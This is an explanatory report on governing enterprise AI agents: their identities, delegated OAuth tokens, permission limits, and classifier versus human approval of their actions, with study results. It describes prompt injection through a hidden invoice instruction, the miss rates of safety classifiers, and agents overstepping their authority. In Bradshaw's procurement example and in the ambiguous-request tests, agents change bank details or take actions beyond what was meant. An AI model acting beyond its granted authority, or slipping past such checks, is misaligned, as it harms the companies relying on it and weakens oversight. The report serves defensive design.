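An agent that makes a mistake or follows a prompt injection can do only as much damage as its access allows, so a company has to decide what each agent may do. It also has to decide whose account the agent uses, because that determines what the log records and what the company can switch off.

### Three ways for an agent to log in

Suppose an agent pays a supplier $1,800 and the payment turns out to be wrong.

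| How the agent logs in | What the payment system's log shows | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| With a clerk's login | The clerk paid | The clerk's login, which also locks out the clerk |
| With a shared service account | The service account paid | The shared account, which also stops every other program that uses it |
| With its own identity, on the clerk's behalf | The agent paid, for the clerk | The agent's access, or only its right to act for this clerk |

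Giving the agent an employee's login is the quickest option to set up. *Back to the Future*, an August post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. The clerk can deny having made the payment, and the company can't prove otherwise. The agent also gets all of the clerk's access, including to files and functions the clerk never uses. Agents on an employee's own computer often work this way, because they run commands under the employee's account.

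A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a hurried team that reuses a service account with broad purchasing rights for an agent that raises orders. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority and contracts it renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The only evidence is chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which fully explains what happened.

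Having its own identity would have made this agent easier to investigate and stop, but would not have prevented the damage. With the same broad rights, it could still have changed the bank details under its own name.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) that every agent should have its own permissions and a separate set delegated by the person it is working for. When the agent uses delegated permissions, its credential should name both the person and the agent. The payment system also has to record both names. If an older system has only one field for the user, the company has to match that system's log with the agent platform's to find the other name.

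Some agents, such as one that looks for duplicate invoices every night, don't work for a particular user. Microsoft recommends that agents use their own identity and permissions for scheduled work like this. It also offers a user-like account for agents it calls "digital workers". In these cases the log shows which agent acted but not on whose behalf, so the company needs a separate record of who is responsible for the agent.

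### What the user, the role and the task all allow

An agent that works for someone should be able to do only what the user, the agent's role and the task all allow. If U, R and T are the sets of actions that each of these permits, the rule is:

agent's authority = U ∩ R ∩ T

Suppose a clerk who may pay up to $10,000 uses an agent whose role allows payments up to $2,000, for a task that covers only supplier A. A trainee who may pay only up to $1,000 uses the same agent.

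| Payment | User | Role | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 to A, for the clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent pays |
| $3,500 to A, for the clerk | Yes | No | Yes | The clerk has to pay |
| $500 to B, for the clerk | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody pays under this task |
| $1,800 to A, for the trainee | No | Yes | Yes | Someone with more authority has to pay |

Without the check on the user, the trainee could get round the $1,000 limit by asking the agent to make the payment.

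When an agent delegates a task to a subagent, the subagent should get no more authority than the agent has for that task. If the agent asks a subagent to pay supplier A a deposit of up to $500, the subagent's limit is $500, even if its role would normally allow $5,000. If that subagent delegates the payment to another, the limit is still $500. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends a maximum length for these chains of delegation. If the clerk withdraws the agent's permission, every permission further down the chain should end too.

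As with the ServiceNow agent's refunds, a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total, and delegation makes this worse. If an agent with a $2,000 limit delegates to three subagents, each with a total budget of $2,000, they can spend $6,000 between them, although none has a higher limit than its parent. The payment system therefore needs to count all the agents' spending toward one running total for the whole task.

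Agents can also combine their permissions in ways nobody planned. If one agent can change suppliers' bank details and another can pay suppliers, together they can send money to any account. Many companies already separate these two duties among their staff, and they need to do the same for agents.

### How an agent can misuse its access for someone else

Suppose an HR agent can read every salary in the company because it prepares reports for HR managers. A salesperson who has no access to the payroll system asks the agent what the rest of the sales team earns. The agent queries the payroll system with its own credential, which is valid, so the system returns the salaries and the agent passes them on. The payroll system checked the request correctly, but it could not identify the salesperson behind it. Security specialists call an agent in this position a "confused deputy".

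The company could tell the agent in its prompt not to reveal salaries, but this works only if the model recognises every way of asking for them. Delegated rights are safer because the payroll system receives the salesperson's name and can refuse the request. The payroll system has to check the salesperson's rights itself, because if only the platform checks who is asking when the conversation starts, a later tool call can still go through on the agent's own authority.

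Delegated rights offer less protection when the user has broad access. Suppose an agent working for the finance director reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. If the agent follows it, the finance system receives the request in the director's name and accepts it, because the director is allowed to make that change. Only limits on the agent's role or the task can block the change.

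These checks also do not protect information that the agent has already read. If the HR agent saves salary figures to a shared memory store while working for an HR manager, the salesperson's agent may find them there later without contacting the payroll system. The memory store therefore needs limits at least as strict as those on the original data.

The same problem arises when specialist agents ask each other for help. An HR agent that has no right to order a laptop can't delegate that right to the IT agent, so the IT agent has to place the order on its own authority. If it orders whatever the HR agent requests, it becomes a confused deputy. It needs to check that the new employee exists and is due a laptop before ordering one.

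### How a delegated token works

OAuth, a widely used standard for access to online services, lets a program act for a user without the user's password. Instead, an identity service gives the program a token that typically records who the user is, which system may accept the token and when it expires.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, issues tokens to agents through Entra Agent ID. An administrator creates a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent, and then an identity for each agent. TrueFoundry, which sells software that can carry out the exchange for agents, documents what happens when an agent acts for a user. For the payment agent, the steps are:

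1. The clerk signs in through an ordinary application, which receives a token for the agent's blueprint.
2. The agent sends this token to Entra, with proof of its own identity, and requests access to the payment system.
3. Entra checks that the token matches the blueprint and, according to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, that the agent belongs to that blueprint.
4. Entra issues a new token that names the clerk as the user and the agent as the one acting. The token is only for the payment system.

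The payment system can then apply both the clerk's and the agent's limits. The agent never handles the clerk's password, because the blueprint can't sign users in. A separate application does that, as Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) explains.

Many agents instead use a long-lived API key, a fixed code that gives access to a service. NIST points out that such a key works for anyone who has it, usually gives broad access, and often ends up unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short-lived token is useful to a thief only until it expires. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

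A short token lifetime also limits how long an agent can keep acting after the company revokes its access, because some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. If tokens last ten minutes and an agent makes a payment every five seconds, it could make up to 120 more payments. At $2,000 each, those would total $240,000 unless the payment system also caps total spending.

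For background work, Entra can give the agent a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens after the clerk has gone home. An agent may therefore keep its access for much longer than ten minutes, even if the company relies on ten-minute tokens, and to stop it the company has to revoke the refresh token too. Deleting the agent's identity is more thorough. Microsoft says this starts an automatic clean-up of everything that depends on the identity, with a "soft delete" that can be undone if someone deletes the wrong agent.

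### Entra identities for other vendors' agents

On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) extended Entra Agent ID to agents on other vendors' platforms, including those of Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The extension is in preview, and Microsoft expects to finish adding the platforms in December. A company connects each platform to Agent 365 once, and each agent on that platform then gets an Entra identity without any change to its code. Administrators can set conditions on the agent's access, assess its risk and revoke its access.

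Some of these connections between Agent 365 and other platforms no longer need a stored key, because one system accepts short-lived proof of identity from the other. Administrators have no key to protect or replace for those connections, but the agents may still use keys to reach other systems.

Microsoft says the features vary by platform, and an Entra identity can control only access that depends on Entra. If a Salesforce agent has a separate key for a delivery company's system, disabling its Entra identity probably won't stop it from using that key. The company running the agent would also have to revoke the key with the delivery company.

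Microsoft also announced controls for agents on employees' own computers. Security staff can restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps working, which they can't do if the two share a login. OpenAI's Frontier takes a similar approach and lets companies use one access system for staff and agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions*.

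### Limits on data, amounts and destinations

An ordinary OAuth permission might let an agent "create payments" without specifying the amount or the recipient. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can narrow that permission to, for example, one payment of up to $2,000 to supplier A. The payment system still has to interpret and enforce these limits.

Limits on data determine which records the agent can read or change. To check an invoice from supplier A, the agent needs that supplier's orders and deliveries, but not the whole ledger.

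Limits on destinations restrict where an agent can send money, messages and files. They are especially useful against prompt injection, because an attacker who wants to steal something needs the agent to send it somewhere. The company might let the agent pay only the bank account on file and email only the supplier's known address. These limits fail if the agent can edit the list of destinations. Bradshaw's procurement agent could have followed a rule to pay only the account on file and still sent money to the wrong one, because it could also change the details on file.

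A company should consider an agent's permissions together, because each may look harmless by itself. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a support agent that can read customer records, search a knowledge base and send email. Each is reasonable for customer support, but together they let the agent send sensitive records outside the company. A company that can't limit what the agent reads could at least limit whom it can email.

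### The state of the standards

No single standard yet covers everything an agent needs, but companies can use existing ones for much of it.

| Standard | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives a program limited access through tokens | Established |
| SPIFFE | Gives running software an identity that it can prove | Established |
| OAuth token exchange | Swaps one token for another, which can have narrower rights | Published |
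| Rich Authorization Requests | Adds details such as amounts and recipients to a request for access | Published |
| Transaction Tokens | Passes details of the original request along a chain of programs and agents | In development |
| WIMSE | Helps software prove its identity across several systems | In development |

Permissions are least settled for long chains of agents. A single agent acting for one user can use existing OAuth methods. But when that agent calls a second, which calls a third, the last system needs a record of who made the original request and how each agent narrowed the permission. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST treats this as an open question and tells companies that depend on long chains to "expect to pioneer".

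In February, NIST asked how companies should identify agents and verify their identity in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST is considering OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP and other standards for a demonstration limited to agents inside a company, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference page for a talk about the project.

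NIST has since published some of the groundwork. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. But the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still asking for comments in November, and there was no working demonstration yet. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" is its abbreviation for "super intelligence".)

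Better token formats may not solve the hardest problems. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, argued in comments to NIST that many of the risks come from weak revocation and poor decisions about whom to trust. That seems right for most of the failures above. Even a perfectly designed token would have given Bradshaw's procurement agent too much access if an administrator had asked for it. Reid and colleagues still count agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on, since a company can't apply its rules to an agent it can't identify.

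Sohail and Haider (2026) point out in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* that MCP doesn't specify who controls the action resulting from a tool call or how to check the input before anything changes. They propose leaving both to the business application.

### Typed action contracts

A typed action contract precisely describes one thing an agent may ask an application to do. A contract for creating a client record, for example, specifies the information required, the permission the user needs, the checks on the input, the code that creates the record and the result the model receives. "Typed" means each piece of information has a defined form, such as a date or an amount.

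The application first works out which actions the user may take, and the model can choose only from those. In one test, a user with restricted rights had access to three of the six actions. Creating a client record was not one of the three, so when the user asked for one, the model replied that it did not have that capability.

If the model chooses an action on the list, the software checks the user's permission again, in case it has changed, and then checks that the required information is present and valid. Riskier actions also need a person's approval before they run. Finally, the application carries out the action with the same code it uses when an employee fills in the form. The model never gets direct access to the database.

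A contract can also require the agent to ask when a request is unclear. In one case, a user asked to update John's phone number, but the system had three clients called John. The application returned all three names and changed nothing until the user chose one.

Sohail and Haider tested their own system in a customer-management application with 25 tasks, most of them designed to provoke mistakes. They ran each task once with all the checks on, and once with three off: the filter on available actions, the validation of input and the wait for approval. The application's own permission checks stayed on throughout.

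| Result | All checks on | Three checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes made | 0 | 2 |
| Unclear names referred back to the user | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tasks that needed further human input | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time for a routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe changes affected the wrong client. The user had permission to make them and the input was valid, so the application's own checks allowed them. Those checks did stop three unauthorised actions that the filter would have kept off the model's list. Existing business software can therefore catch many permission errors by itself, but it is much less likely to catch a permitted action on the wrong record.

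The difference in completed tasks is harder to interpret. Seven of the eight failures with the checks off involved unclear names or requests with several steps, two of the seven kinds of task. The system completed all six routine tasks with the checks on and five with them off. The approval step may have helped with longer requests by slowing the model down rather than by adding human judgement. Without it, the model sent several actions in quick succession, so an invoice for a new client could fail because the client didn't exist yet. A system that waited for each step to finish, without human approval, might have done as well.

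The test is also small. If the two versions were equally good and the runs were independent, a gap of at least six completed tasks would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Sohail and Haider turned off all three checks together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. A stronger model might mix up clients less often, but it would still need a way to find out which John the user meant.

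Their claim that the system is 13.5 times as fast as a person is weaker still. They did not time anyone doing the tasks. They took the figure for a person, 81 seconds per action, from industry estimates and compared it with their own measurements of the system.

The strongest argument for typed contracts, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that the application enforces them. If it refuses every payment above $2,000, no wording in a prompt or an invoice can change that, as long as the code is correct and the agent has no other way to pay. A contract protects much less against a payment that is within the limit but shouldn't happen, such as a second payment of the same invoice, unless somebody has written a check for that too.

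### Do narrow permissions make agents useless?

Agents are most useful when nobody knows in advance what they will need. In the case of the 120 chairs, the agent solved the problem by searching the buyer's email. If an administrator had given it access only to invoices, orders and deliveries, it could not have done that, and a clerk would have had to do the work. NIST describes the same flexibility as a risk, because an agent with broad access may try unexpected tools and data to reach its goal.

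A company can keep much of this flexibility by letting an agent read more than it can change. The invoice agent could read all correspondence about the order but only draft an amendment. Broad reading access becomes dangerous, though, if the agent can also email anyone, because it could send what it reads to strangers.

Another option is temporary access, which would let the agent search the buyer's messages for this order number until the task ends. Somebody has to grant that access, though, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. A fixed rule would avoid some of these requests, for example by giving the agent access to messages about any order whose invoice doesn't match.

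How a system refuses a request also affects how useful the agent is. In Sohail and Haider's test, a user asked for a new client record without giving an email address or phone number. With the checks on, the model received a list of the missing fields and asked the user for them, which took one round. With the checks off, it received only a general error, guessed, and succeeded on the third attempt. A limit hinders an agent less when the agent can find out what it did wrong. A test with one client isn't enough to confirm this as a general rule, but it matches how people deal with forms.

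The objection about administrators' work is harder to answer. If a company has 200 agents and sets limits on data, amounts and destinations for each one in ten systems, it has 6,000 settings to maintain. If the agents fall into eight roles, it can set the limits by role and maintain only 240. The limits for each user already exist, and software can often take a task's limits from the task itself. For example, an invoice names the supplier and the amount.

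This saves work only if the existing permissions are sound. Employees tend to accumulate access as they change jobs, and an agent can search all of it much faster than they can. Contracts also take effort to write. In Sohail and Haider's system, a mistake in the contract for updating clients caused five failed attempts in a row before they corrected it.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends putting the most effort into securing the agents that can do the most harm. For an agent that answers common questions from public information, it accepts a narrow service account, basic logging and regular changes of credentials. An agent that reads sensitive data should get access only for the current task. For agents that handle money or administer systems, it recommends the full set of controls, including delegated tokens, continuous checks and human involvement. This approach is sensible, but a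 company has to reclassify an agent when it gets a new tool, because a question-answering agent that can issue refunds is no longer low-risk.

There seem to be no good measurements of how much administrators' time these controls take, or how often narrow permissions stop agents from finishing useful work. Broad access saves time immediately and does harm only when something goes wrong, so companies will probably grant too much access more often than too little. NIST argues that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path". The same is probably true for employees, who will keep lending agents their own logins if it takes two weeks to get an agent its own identity.

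## Who should approve an agent's actions while it works?

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but a company still has to decide who checks permitted actions before the agent takes them. This can be a person or a permission classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in the person's place. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests on coding agents, where a classifier stopped far more of the obviously dangerous commands than people who had to approve everything. The classifier did much worse when an action was wrong only because it broke a rule that nobody had stated.

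### Four ways to approve

Suppose the agent investigating the invoice for 120 chairs needs to fetch the order, query the warehouse, search the buyer's email and submit an amendment. If a clerk has to approve every action, they get four prompts, though only the last action changes anything. If the clerk approves a plan instead, they see all four steps together before the agent starts.

The company could also require approval for risky actions only. Its list of risky actions includes changes to orders, so the clerk would have to approve only the amendment. A permission classifier uses a model to compare each action with the clerk's request, and the clerk may see no prompt.

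| Who approves | What the person sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person, for every action | Each action as it comes up | People stop reading the prompts |
| A person, for the plan | The intended steps, before work starts | A step can still go wrong in its details |
| A person, for risky actions only | Actions on the company's list | The list may leave out a harmful action |
| A permission classifier | Mostly the actions it blocks | It may not know the rule that makes an action wrong |

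Companies can combine these approaches. In Claude Code, a user can approve a plan and then let the classifier check the individual steps, while a company rule still requires a person to approve certain commands.

Many coding agents have a mode that skips nearly all checks, which Anthropic recommends only in isolated environments. Administrators can forbid the equivalent mode in GitHub Copilot (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

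### Approval fatigue

NIST's warning about too many requests describes approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of prompts for individual actions. That figure doesn't prove fatigue by itself, because if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

The ways users avoid prompts are better evidence. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted the classifier because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks. A company that requires approval for every action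 may therefore have less oversight than one that requires it for only a few.

Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Rejecting a plan in Claude Code sends the agent back to planning, so many rejections probably concerned the approach rather than any danger, and the gap doesn't measure how much more carefully users checked plans. Still, users clearly do read plans and change them. A plan is easier to review than a command because it is in ordinary language and comes up once per task, and the user knows what the task is for. Judging a command takes technical knowledge, and the next one may arrive seconds later.

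### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, introduced in March in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier. For example, if a developer asks the agent to clear out old test data and it proposes a command that deletes a cloud storage folder, the classifier may review the command instead of the developer.

1. Claude Code first applies any rules that the company or the developer has written. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule brings up a prompt for a person, and an allow rule usually lets the command run. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let the agent run any code it likes.
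2. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with exceptions for sensitive files such as its own settings. The deletion in cloud storage is neither, so it goes to the classifier.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision without reasoning. Anthropic has tuned this first stage to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs.
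4. If the first stage objects, a second stage looks at the same material again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
5. If the second stage blocks the command too, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke. It can then look for a safer way or ask the developer.

The second stage mainly reduces interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. But the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Anthropic accepted that trade-off for coding, but a company whose agents make payments might prefer more interruptions and fewer missed actions.

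The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so instructions hidden in a web page or file can't reach it. When Anthropic tried adding this material, the classifier caught fewer dangerous actions.

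This protection also hides useful evidence from the classifier. If a developer says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job 4471, the classifier can't see the search result that shows whose job that is.

Delegation needs its own checks because a subagent receives the lead agent's instructions as if they came from the user. The classifier checks the task before the subagent starts, then the subagent's actions, and finally its report.

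### What auto mode never allows, and when it asks a person

According to Anthropic, only one of the classifier's built-in rules is absolute. The agent may not send data such as code or passwords to an outside destination that the company hasn't marked as trusted, even if the user asks it to. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own absolute rules.

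The other blocks depend on what the user has said. By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including changing live systems, mass-deleting data in cloud storage, granting new access rights and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite the project's shared history if the user directly asks for that, but not if the user only says "clean up the repo". Each approval normally covers one action.

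A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy anything until the user has reviewed it. The classifier rereads this message at each check, but the limit can be lost when the harness summarises a long conversation to save space. For lasting limits, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier checks the action.

Auto mode pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. Companies cannot change these limits. The limits guard against an agent that keeps trying blocked actions, but not against dangerous actions that the classifier misses, since those don't count as blocks.

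An agent that runs overnight may have nobody available to approve its actions. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. Now it blocks the action and lets the agent continue the rest of the task, so whoever collects the work in the morning has to check for missing steps.

### Testers and a dangerous command

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

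Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that it had allowed. Both therefore missed 110 commands, and adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

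Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps they couldn't tell what the command would do, or they assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

That second possibility is a serious weakness of the experiment, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. "Clearly dangerous" commands are the easiest kind for a classifier to recognise. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

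Still, to match the classifier, developers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That seems unlikely for someone who answers dozens of prompts an hour, but quite possible for an engineer who approves one change to a customer database each week. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier does better than people who approve prompts out of habit, but it provides little evidence about careful approval of a few important actions.

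### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The model found serious harm, meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

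These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode causes more harm overall. Suppose developers run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. If 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions contain serious harm, the rates are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, as Anthropic found, even though auto mode has caused more harm. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged.

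Users also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The result agrees with the tester experiment but is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's finding that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes is similarly weak evidence, because the people who switched to it may already have been the heaviest users.

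### Why the miss rates differ so much

At launch, Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier allowed 17 per cent of the actions it should have blocked (the miss rate) and blocked 0.4 per cent of acceptable actions (the false-block rate). Days later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a miss rate of 81 per cent from the first independent test, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

Researchers gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine maintenance of software systems. The user's goal was clear, but the request left open which items the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Some of the resulting actions never went to the classifier that decides whether to block them. Among the 160 that did, the classifier blocked 29.7 per cent of the actions it should have blocked and 31.9 per cent of those it should have allowed, so on these requests it could not tell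 the two apart.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The miss rates were 54 per cent for Claude Code, 80 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each classifier judged the actions of its own agent. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 actions that went too far, while Codex's proposed 84.

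| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7 per cent | Not measured on these |
| Anthropic, artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7 per cent | Not reported |
| Anthropic, the testers' dangerous commands | 11 per cent | Not reported |
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that went too far | 17 per cent | 0.4 per cent, on ordinary work |
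| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests, newer version | 54 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests, early version | 81 per cent (70.3 per cent of those it checked) | 31.9 per cent |

Most of the difference comes from the kinds of action in each test. A command that sends passwords to a stranger is wrong whoever runs it. In the ambiguous requests, an action could be wrong because of a rule that existed only in the researchers' answer key. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of support tickets. The key allowed it to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so. Of the 143 actions that went too far across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

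Anthropic's 17 per cent figure has the opposite bias. It is based on 52 actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so the sample excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true rate for this kind of action could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request about what the agent could touch, such as Alex's files in the development environment that are part of a particular component. On the same actions, the miss rates fell to 8 per cent for Claude Code, 20 per cent for Qwen Code and 20 to 26 per cent for Codex, and false blocks fell to 2 or 3 per cent. Switching to a stronger model didn't consistently help.

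The statements had an even larger effect on the agents. When the three agents redid the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no action that exceeded them in 384 attempts. A company can probably prevent more mistakes by telling the agent whose files it may delete than by buying a better classifier. However, the researchers wrote these limits from the answer key, so real instructions will be less complete.

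The classifiers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A company that sees the classifier block an action in one test can't assume it will block the same action next time.

A company's own miss rate will depend on how clearly its staff write requests. For example, the classifier might miss 11 per cent of obviously wrong actions and 54 per cent of actions that are wrong because of an unstated rule. It would then miss about 20 per cent of all wrong actions if a fifth of them broke unstated rules, and about 33 per cent if half did.

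### Cursor's classifier

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has made a similar classifier the default for new users. Unlike Anthropic's, it can open project files before classifying an action, because whether a command that runs a script is safe depends on what the script contains. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once.

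Cursor developed the classifier with 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and with artificial cases of the worst failures. It also ran the same cases repeatedly to find those where the decision kept changing. Gomes and McPeak, who write for Cursor, report figures showing that the classifier seldom interrupts people, but they don't publish a miss rate, which is the share of actions it should stop but allows. The low interruption rate doesn't show that the classifier catches these actions, because one that allowed everything would interrupt people even less.

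### Would this work in finance or HR?

A classifier can often recognise a dangerous command from its text, such as an instruction to delete a whole database. But a payment of $1,800 to supplier A looks the same whether the company owes the money or paid it last week. The classifier would need the payment history to tell, and that is the kind of tool result that Anthropic withholds from it. A pay rise of 30 per cent might be a typing error or a promotion, and perhaps only the manager knows which.

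There is little data on such work. Yang and colleagues included 16 banking tasks and 20 Slack tasks in their study. Across these tasks, the classifiers blocked about 12 per cent of acceptable actions in Claude Code, 13 per cent in Qwen Code and 0.7 per cent in Codex. There are no miss rates for these tasks. At 12 per cent, an agent that prepares 200 acceptable payments a day would have 24 of them blocked, and someone would have to sort those out.

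Anthropic is extending classifiers beyond coding, although its August results apply only to Claude Code. According to Anthropic, by early November a setting called "Judge risky actions" was on by default for agents that companies created in the Claude Managed Agents console. Until comparable tests exist for office work, a company should rely more on fixed limits in its finance and HR systems, such as a maximum payment or a check for duplicate invoices, and treat the classifier as an extra safeguard.

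### Which actions still need a person?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers and staff depend on. It also warns in its documentation against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

The evidence supports a somewhat broader rule. A person should approve an action if a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, especially if that person has relevant information that the classifier lacks. Such actions include changing live systems, making large payments, changing a supplier's bank details, granting new access rights, and deleting records that belong to someone else. For low-stakes, reversible actions, asking for approval probably does more harm than good because it gets people used to clicking "approve".

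Few actions would need approval if the rule covered only irreversible ones. In Anthropic's February sample, 0.8 per cent of calls were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would need about four approvals. A reviewer who took two minutes over each would spend eight minutes a day, compared with more than 40 minutes if they took five seconds to approve each of the 500 calls.

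The testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that fewer prompts won't be enough if people can't judge what they see. An approval request for new bank details should show the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers and where the change came from, rather than the command that makes the change. It should also go to someone who can check with the supplier. None of these studies tested this kind of prompt, so how much it would help is unknown.

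Planning is a good time to settle limits that a classifier can't infer, such as whose files the agent may delete. If the user then states those limits in a message, the classifier can check the agent's actions against a clearer request.

Companies that use Claude Code may already have handed most approvals to the classifier. In August, auto mode was still optional for enterprise customers. Since late September, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or the company chose another setting. Sessions still start in manual mode at organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Administrators at other organisations can make manual approval the default or turn auto mode off. Anthropic said in October that it would email enterprise administrators before changing the default in its other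 apps.

Under the default rules, a developer can lift the block on a change to a live system by asking for that exact change, so the same person requests and approves it. A company that wants a second person to approve has to build that requirement into its software release system.

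## Do people catch mistakes in an agent's finished work?

An agent's work can pass every permission check and approval and still be wrong, so many companies have a person review it before anyone uses it. In three small experiments from 2026, reviewers missed 35 to 70 per cent of the errors, depending mostly on what they could see of the agent's work. They were often confident in work that was wrong.

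### Hidden defects and confident reviewers

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave a coding agent and six short programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew some Python. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

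Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, or 39 per cent. Nine of 12 people fixed a defect in a billing task, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Yet average confidence was between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5 on every task, and participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. A manager will therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

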